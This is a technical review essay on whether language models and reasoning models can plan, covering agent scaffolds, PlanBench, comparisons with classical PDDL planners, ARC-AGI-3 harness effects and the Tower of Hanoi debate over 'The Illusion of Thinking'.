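The experiments also depend little on the modules' likeness to brain regions. The prompts describe the puzzle and the task without mentioning the brain, and MAP would run the same way if the Monitor were renamed "rule checker". Removing the Monitor shows that checking rules is useful, but it does not show that the anterior cingulate cortex is a good model for how to check them. Webb and colleagues themselves trace tree search and the use of subgoals to AI research of the 1950s. They ran the complete design, with all six modules and tree search, only on the Tower of Hanoi, and left out parts as needed for other tasks.

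One can defend using the brain as a source of ideas rather than as evidence. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can be combined in far too many ways for engineers to try them all, and that theories of the mind suggest combinations worth trying. MAP is one of their examples. They describe MAP as a template with six parts and reasoning models as a template with one, and compare the latter to psychologists' practice of asking people to think aloud. This is a sensible case for reading neuroscience, but it applies equally to old search algorithms, which Liu and colleagues also recommend.

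A scaffold can also work well without any such parallel. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that assigns each move of a Tower of Hanoi to a separate agent, chooses among several answers by vote, and discards answers that seem unreliable. It completed more than a million moves without an error, using decomposition and error correction, which are familiar ideas in engineering.

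Momennejad hopes for architectures beyond transformers that would build MAP's several levels and roles into a single system, which she expects to improve reliability and safety as well as performance. The first preprint suggests going beyond prompting by training the modules together on many tasks, which could remove the need to write new prompts for each task and perhaps let the system plan in unfamiliar settings. This is a reasonable research programme, but every module in MAP is itself a transformer, so MAP's success is not evidence that transformers are the obstacle. Evidence for a different architecture would require a system that uses one and outperforms a transformer with similar training and computation.

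### Similar designs on reasoning models

Nobody appears to have published a test of MAP itself on a reasoning model. The closest test is in *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (Hao, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Its scaffold, BIGMAS, is inspired by global workspace theory, which holds that specialized brain processes coordinate by broadcasting information through a shared workspace. For each problem, a language model designs a team of up to ten agents, which read from and write to a common record. Another agent reads the whole record and chooses which agent acts next.

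Hao and colleagues tested it on 100 Tower of London puzzles with solutions of one to eight moves. The percentages solved include these:

| Model | Alone | With BIGMAS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 79 | 87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40 | 46 |
| Claude 4.5 with reasoning | 57 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 98 |

The scaffold helped every model in the table, so reasoning models could still benefit from outside coordination, and Claude with reasoning benefited greatly. But switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek's score by 73 points, while adding the scaffold raised it by only 14. DeepSeek could evidently make up most of its shortfall on this task without separate modules. The brain-inspired design also had little advantage over ordinary search. With DeepSeek's standard version, Tree of Thoughts solved 18 per cent and BIGMAS solved 20 per cent.

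Hao and colleagues argue that the shared record gives agents a visible, checkable account of the problem's state, which no single model can have. But a single model can also write down the state and check it in its chain of thought. BIGMAS used more tokens than the single models, and the researchers did not give those models a matching budget, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation.

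Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did match the budgets, and got the opposite result on planning. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting items in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 35 per cent for the best kind of team and 17 per cent for the worst. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team with a central coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

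These teams divided the work differently from MAP, whose modules propose and check the same move, so the result doesn't refute MAP's design. Kim and colleagues also found that central checking limited the spread of errors, which supports having something like a Monitor. But more agents do not guarantee better coordination. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, working on the Tower of Hanoi in dialogue did worse than a single copy prompted a few moves at a time. The pair began to struggle at four disks because the copies kept moving the disks back and forth, usually without breaking a rule.

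## How reasoning models perform on planning problems

Researchers in automated planning, like neuroscientists, doubted that language models could plan, but they reached this view without appealing to the brain. Their field has had working planners since about 1970, so they could compare a language model with a program that undoubtedly plans and check every answer by machine. Their early results are now out of date, but researchers still give later models the same kinds of test.

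### The critique from automated planning

From 2022 on, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University published papers with titles such as *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Their benchmark, PlanBench, appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. Many of its problems involve stacking blocks or delivering packages, and a program checks whether each plan is valid. GPT-4 solved about a third of the block problems. When the researchers gave the actions misleading names, it solved almost none.

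Kambhampati and colleagues thought the second result explained the first. In their view, a language model retrieves text that resembles plans in its training data, so it depends on familiar wording. They also pointed out that a model uses the same amount of computation on each token whether the problem is trivial or very hard, which would be odd if it were searching for a plan. They doubted that a model could correct its answers by checking them, because GPT-4 was bad at spotting errors in its own solutions to graph-colouring problems.

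The doubt about self-checking conflicts with Mondal and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could recognize an invalid move when asked about it separately. The tasks may explain the difference, since comparing one move with a short list of rules is easier than checking a whole colouring. Mondal and colleagues' remedy, MAP, uses GPT-4 to check the moves GPT-4 proposes, while the planning researchers' remedy, LLM-Modulo, uses conventional software to accept or reject plans suggested by a language model.

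*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) presented this design. The evidence came from models that wrote little or no reasoning before they answered, although the title sounds like a claim about every possible language model. The argument about computation per token is much weaker when a model writes a long chain of thought.

### Four blocks in PDDL

Planning researchers usually write their problems in PDDL. Suppose that block C sits on block A, while A, B and D stand on the table. A robot hand that can hold one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B, B on C and C on D. A task file gives the start and the goal:

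```
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable d)
       (clear b) (clear c) (clear d) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c) (on c d)))
```

A block is clear if nothing lies on it. A separate domain file defines the actions, which are the same for every problem about blocks. This is the definition of stacking:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
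  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To put x on y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty and y is no longer clear. The file therefore specifies the transitions through general rules, whereas CogEval's prompts listed them one by one. Four blocks can form 73 arrangements, and ten blocks can form almost 59 million. A map of that size is too large to write out, so a planner has to generate the parts it needs.

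The order of the steps matters too. A hasty solver might begin by freeing A and putting it on B, which achieves one of the three goals. But B is then no longer clear, and the solver has to take A off again before B can go on C. The shortest plan has six steps, shown here with three sets of names:

| Step | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack c a | feast c a | vq3 h2 p4 |
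| 2 | stack c d | overcome c d | m8k h2 j9 |
| 3 | pick-up b | attack b | zt1 w7 |
| 4 | stack b c | overcome b c | m8k w7 h2 |
| 5 | pick-up a | attack a | zt1 p4 |
| 6 | stack a b | overcome a b | m8k p4 w7 |

PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld replaces the meaningful names in a planning problem with misleading ones, a technique called obfuscation. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, which uses only the preconditions and effects of each action. If a language model's score collapses, the model must have relied on the names. That doesn't prove it was only retrieving text, since people also find many logic puzzles harder when the content is abstract.

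### o1 on PlanBench

Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview on PlanBench within days of the model's release in 2024 and published a fuller evaluation in 2025. o1-preview solved about 98 per cent of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, while the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, had solved about 63 per cent. It also solved about 53 per cent of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, on which no earlier model had reached 5 per cent.

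o1-preview solved only about 24 per cent of problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with no solution. It correctly identified 27 as unsolvable but produced a plan for more than half. A conventional planner that searches exhaustively can establish that no plan exists, at least for small problems.

These results ruled out the broadest reading of the 2024 title. Earlier models had solved almost none of the obfuscated problems, while a transformer trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning solved half of them without an outside verifier. But the ordinary problems were too easy to show how large the improvement was.

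### New problems and strong planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026 to add newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks, and their shortest plans have at most 16 steps. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

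Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A plan of any length counted if the standard validator, VAL, found it valid. The competing planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. One was LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, and the others were DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and Seipp had helped to write Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to want it to lose.

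Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, Scorpion Maidu 234, DecStar 227, GPT-5 205 and LAMA 204. These are the results by domain, out of 45:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
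| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is best read as rough parity. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. The scores also seem to fluctuate. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous version, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings, and it is hard to see how random strings could help. Even so, specialists had refined these planners for years, and the models matched them without any outside program.

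The improvement across OpenAI's own models is more striking than the comparison with the planners. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random strings, and GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is likely due to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. OpenAI probably changed other things between the two models, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Hao and colleagues' Tower of London test isolates the effect of reasoning better, because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

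### Long plans and hard searches

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. A single wrong step invalidates a plan, so if errors were independent, a model would need to get each step right 99.65 per cent of the time to have an even chance of completing 200 steps, and 99.96 per cent for 1,729. GPT-4 often went wrong within four steps in CogEval, so the reasoning models must be much better at keeping track of where their actions lead, at least in some domains.

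A long plan doesn't always require much search. Corrêa and colleagues could read Gemini's reasoning, and in Blocksworld it often used a well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This always works, and the difficulty with 477 blocks is doing it without a mistake. The models did particularly well in domains with repetitive actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and must pick up enough single-use spanners to tighten all the nuts at the end. People see this at once, but the shortcuts that planners use to estimate distance from a goal can fail to account for each spanner working only once. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 Spanner tasks, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them.

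Finding such a recipe is still planning, because the solver has to work out in advance that it will reach the goal, but it differs from exploring many branches. Sokoban probably offers fewer recipes. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner may stay there for good, and the player has to foresee this several moves earlier. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the Sokoban tasks, fewer than any of the planners. This is consistent with the trouble Huang and colleagues' smaller models had judging what remains reachable.

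The gap was even wider in Rovers, where Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. The vehicles carry different equipment and must divide many goals among themselves, so the difficulty may be keeping track of which vehicle can do what. In Miconic, all three planners solved every task, while Gemini failed nine. An elevator that picks up every passenger and then stops at every floor always succeeds, so those failures look more like slips in writing out a long list of steps than failures to find a method.

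### Recognizing a problem without its names

Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of actions, relations and objects with random strings, the strictest kind of obfuscation. Compared with tasks that kept the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7 per cent fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 12.9 per cent fewer, GPT-5 25.9 per cent fewer and DeepSeek-R1 40.8 per cent fewer. The names helped every model, but the best one did nearly as well without them.

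In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out from the preconditions and effects alone that an obfuscated problem was Sokoban. It consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport too, but never the other four domains. Some of its success in the recognized domains may therefore come from familiarity with similar problems, which would partly defeat the purpose of obfuscation.

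The scores suggest that recognition explains little of the result. Gemini's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not, a loss of seven tasks in each group. Recognizing Sokoban behind random strings is itself an achievement, since the model has to compare the structure of two problems that share no words. Kambhampati and colleagues had instead expected a model to fail once the familiar words were gone.

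Gemini also wrote much more reasoning for the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. This is relevant to the argument about computing time because the model used more computation on the version that was harder for it.

### Cost and guarantees

A conventional planner typically solves these tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even when they solve as many tasks. This inefficiency is a good reason not to use a language model to route trucks, but it has no bearing on whether the models plan.

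The planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. This requires ruling out every shorter plan, and the method of putting all the blocks on the table doesn't help. In the four-block problem, that method would put C on the table first and take eight steps instead of six. Language models also can't guarantee that a plan is valid or that they will find one if it exists. VAL ensured that the accepted plans were valid by discarding the others, much as LLM-Modulo would. But the models could not try again after a rejection, so they produced the accepted plans without VAL's help.

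### PlanBench in 2026

The older benchmark now has little left to test in the best cases. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which a language model translates a problem into PDDL, other calls to the model repair the translation, and a conventional planner solves it. They compared it with the same models working alone, on 50 problems of each kind in three separate runs. The percentages solved were:

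| | Depots | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Obfuscated logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 99.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with planner | 99.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 21.3 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with planner | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper model in its series, gained nothing from the planner. It solved 97 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems by itself, while GPT-4 solved 27.4 per cent as part of MAP.

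GPT-5.4's poor scores are surprising because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6 per cent on its own on the same four sets. A setting that limited GPT-5.4's reasoning seems a more likely cause than a real loss of ability. The grading may also have distorted the results, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan, written in ordinary language, matched a reference solution, and it might have rejected valid plans that took another route. These figures are less reliable than Corrêa and colleagues', but a grading error is very unlikely to have turned failure into 97 per cent on all four sets.

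With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems. It could evidently describe them correctly, including the obfuscated ones, even when it could not solve them itself. CogEval showed a similar gap between listing connections and chaining them. Here, however, a model from another company closed the gap without outside help.

### Many requirements at once

Everyday planning problems have proved harder for reasoning models to master. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026), which is separate from the similarly named PlanBench, covers more than 30 types of task, such as staff rotas, delivery routes, hiring plans and emergency response. Each of its 467 problems includes all the information needed to solve it and a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 63 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 per cent for Gemini 3.1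 Pro and 33 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

The same models met most of the individual requirements, with averages of 92 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 88 per cent for Gemini. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can make locally correct decisions without integrating them into a consistent plan. However, ordinary accumulation of errors would produce a similar gap between meeting individual requirements and meeting all of them. If a model meets each of six requirements independently with a probability of 0.9235, it meets all six with a probability of 0.9235⁶, or about 0.62. The gap alone therefore doesn't show a special weakness in coordination.

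Problems with more requirements were harder. GPT-5.4 solved 63 per cent of those with two to six requirements and 40 per cent of those with 15 or more. It also did worse when the problem statement was very long. About two thirds of its failures came from a wrong calculation or assignment, 15 per cent from leaving out a requirement and 11 per cent from losing track of a changing situation.

Some of the decline may come from the grading. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether a plan met each requirement. If it wrongly rejected 2 per cent of met requirements, a faultless plan with 15 requirements would fail about 26 per cent of the time. Many of the tasks also differ from planning as Dolan and Dayan define it. Drawing up a rota, for example, means satisfying many conditions together, and often no action changes the situation in which the next is taken. La Malfa and colleagues make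 the same distinction about another benchmark of meetings and trips.

Zhao and colleagues also used 300 such problems to train a Qwen model with 30 billion weights by reinforcement learning. Its share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner, a separate trip-planning benchmark, rose from 29 to 47 per cent. An earlier attempt with about 1,000 problems had brought no clear gains, and the researchers suspect that those problems had too many acceptable answers. For the successful set, they favoured problems with one definite best solution. This is direct evidence that practice with checkable answers can improve planning on new tasks without changing the network's design.

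### Structure and vocabulary

A problem can be hard because it needs many steps or because its description is hard to understand. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) separated the two by renaming more and more of the actions and relations in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. The shortest plan for each problem stayed the same. Qwen 2.5-72B found a valid plan for 67.5 per cent of the problems with ordinary names, 47.5 per cent with half of the names replaced and 40 per cent with all of them replaced.

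They also tested ways to predict how many steps a problem needs without solving it. The best was an old planning technique that ignores anything an action undoes. For the four-block tower, it counts two steps to put C on D, two to put B on C and three to put A on B, since C has to come off A first. The estimate of seven is one too many because it counts the removal of C twice. Across three domains, such estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan.

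A problem's structure is therefore easy to measure but cannot fully predict how well a language model will do. The experiment shows this for a 2024 model that had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning and could write at most 2,048 tokens. It lost about two fifths of its successes, roughly the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1 in Corrêa and colleagues' test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's much smaller loss suggests that language models are becoming less dependent on names.

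### Exploring an unfamiliar game

All these problems state the rules in advance. A fairer comparison with Tolman's rats would make the model discover the rules before it can plan.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested language models on the video game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3 per cent) work. In 500 attempts, o1 found an average of 177 elements, GPT-4o found 35, and the two sizes of Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9. People found an average of 42.

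The researchers distinguished two reasons to try an element. One is uncertainty, which is high for an element that the player has seldom used. They measured it as

U = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen that element. The other is empowerment, the prospect of opening up further combinations. "Human", for instance, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People considered both. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mostly on uncertainty, whereas o1 gave more weight to empowerment than people did.

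Pan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the larger Llama model. The information most closely related to its choices appeared in the first layer and information about uncertainty in the second, but information about empowerment was clearest in layer 72. They infer that the model makes a choice before computing what it might lead to, which they call thinking too fast. A chain of thought would help with this, because what the late layers compute for one token can influence the next token. They could not examine o1's internal activity to confirm that it works this way.

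The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the models always had 500 attempts, while the 29,493 human players made 4,691,033 in total, an average of about 159 each. Lists of the game's combinations are also easy to find online, so o1 may have known some of them. The combinations mostly follow common sense, so a player can guess that water and fire make steam without exploring. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is more informative, since both had the same number of attempts, but o1's advantage may reflect better use of general knowledge as much as better exploration.

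### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, removes most of that knowledge. It consists of abstract, turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, infer what counts as winning and apply the lessons to harder levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists the abilities involved as exploration, model formation, goal inference and planning. At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for people and 0.26 per cent for the leading AI models.

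The gap closed within months. These are later scores, in per cent, under two arrangements for running the models:

| Model | Date of report | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), a news report in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

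OpenAI had already found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent on the standard harness, did much better when its reasoning was retained and the conversation was condensed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with these settings the model solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

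Neither setting tells the model anything about the game or how to search it, so much of the failure under the standard harness seems to come from lost information, not from an inability to plan. This gives the neuroscientists' argument some support, because an agent in an unfamiliar place needs a memory of what has happened there, and providing that memory is one of the functions of the hippocampus. But for the model, a stored record of its own reasoning was enough to provide it.

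Under the standard harness, more reasoning also improved GPT-6 Astra's play, as one would expect of planning. The model scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost about half as much ($26,098 against $48,090) because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game, so the program called it less often. With the adapter, extra effort made little difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a score of 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none.

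ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. This kind of written model is a cognitive map in the functional sense, since Astra built it through exploration and used it to choose actions. Gemma and OLMo, by contrast, could barely use their internal grids.

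Other teams obtained high scores by building more software around the model. A system from NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent on the public games, which developers can study in advance. The agent in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics processor and no internet access. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

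The scores depend on both discovering the rules and planning with them, so they can't show how good a model is at each. They also don't isolate the ability to adapt to a change, unlike Tolman's detour experiment. A test like Tolman's would let a model master a game, then change one rule or the goal and count the actions the model wastes before it adapts. An agent with a usable map should waste only a few actions.

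## Tower puzzles

Neuropsychologists test planning with two puzzles, the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move balls or disks between three pegs. People with damage to the frontal lobes tend to do badly on both. The Tower of Hanoi became widely known as a test of reasoning models in June 2025, after researchers at Apple reported that the models failed completely once the tower had enough disks.

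### The Tower of London

Tim Shallice introduced the Tower of London in 1982 as a test for patients with brain damage, and found that those with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere had particular trouble with it. The puzzle has a red, a green and a blue ball, and three pegs of different heights. The tallest peg holds three balls, the middle one two and the shortest one. The person moves one ball at a time, always from the top of a peg, and has to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

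Žužek, in *Analiza kognitivnih zmogljivosti LLM* (2025), gives an example. Peg 1 holds red on top of green, peg 2 holds blue, and peg 3 is empty. In the target, all three balls are on peg 1, with red at the bottom, green in the middle and blue on top. Moving blue straight to its target position on top of peg 1 is a mistake, because red and green are still in the wrong order underneath and blue would have to come off again. The shortest solution takes five moves. Red goes to peg 3 and green to peg 2, then red, green and blue go to peg 1 in that order.

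Like the Stroop task and card sorting, this problem requires the solver to resist an obvious response. The solver needs only a small cognitive map, because the balls have just 36 possible arrangements.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi starts with n disks on one peg, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The usual solution is recursive. To move n disks from the first peg to the third, move the top n − 1 disks to the second peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. The smaller stack moves by the same method. If T(n) is the number of moves,

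T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves for three disks and 1,023 for ten, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are together on one peg.

The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi takes some thought to find, but it makes each move easy to choose. If k is written in binary, the position of the first 1 from the right shows which disk moves at step k, counting from the smallest. Step 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always moves around the pegs in the same direction, so its destination is easy to work out. It is hard to do this a thousand times without a mistake, especially for someone who must keep track of ten disks without pegs to look at.

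The Modular Agentic Planner reduced GPT-4's failures on three-disk problems. The length of the solution can't have caused those failures, because no three-disk problem needs more than seven moves, though it might cause failures on ten disks.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present.

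The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran Claude with and without reasoning, and compared R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of its attempts with eight disks and failed with nine.

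Two further results were more surprising. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size at which they began to fail, even though they were mostly far below their output length limits. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the recursive algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, presented the findings as support for Kambhampati's earlier critique.

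### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for at most 12 disks. Models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long. But as Lawsen concedes, most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit.

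In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. The models therefore made errors long before they ran out of space.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had counted those cases as failures. They later removed those cases, and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

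Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, so their result does not hold for all reasoning models. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes about 200 crossings but is easy, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, a shorter puzzle, because it had difficulty finding one of the very few solutions.

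On the Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. They conclude that the limitation is real, and a lack of room for the answer clearly doesn't fully explain it. But splitting up the task also makes it harder in one respect, because with each new prompt the model has to work out how to continue from the middle of a solution.

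Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The programs show that the models knew the method, but the method is in many textbooks, and the computer running the program, rather than the model, generates the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student using software in an exam on integration. Both sides have a point, because a model can write the program without carrying out the method itself, as it must when it lists the moves.

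The blogger Sean Goedecke suggested that the algorithm did not help because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that providing an algorithm also did not help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. However, their Checker Jumping algorithm only tells the model to try every legal move and back up from dead ends. The model still has to do the whole search, so this comparison does not show that models fail to carry out a known solution.

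### Small errors over 1,023 moves

Suppose that every move has the same small chance of going wrong, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the attempt. If p is the chance of getting one move right, the chance of solving the puzzle is p raised to the number of moves. These are the percentages of attempts that would succeed:

| Disks | Moves | One error per 100 moves | One per 1,000 | One per 10,000 |
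|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0 | 2 | 66 |

A model can average only about one error per 1,500 moves if it is to have an even chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks. Success falls steeply as disks are added because each one doubles the length of the solution. A sudden collapse is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped reasoning at a certain puzzle size.

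The calculation fits R1's scores fairly well. R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to about one error in 150 moves. At that rate, it would solve about 3 per cent with nine disks, or less than one attempt in 25, so a score of zero is unsurprising.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that, once a model is accurate enough, a slight gain in accuracy per step lets it finish much longer tasks. By the same arithmetic, a model that gets 99 per cent of moves right has an even chance of completing 69 moves. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to 693 moves.

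But real errors are not independent. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model running without reasoning, attempted seven disks. It made 22 correct moves, then put a large disk on a smaller one, continued with invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although seven disks need 127. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, because long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate does not predict that, nor does it explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the larger puzzles.

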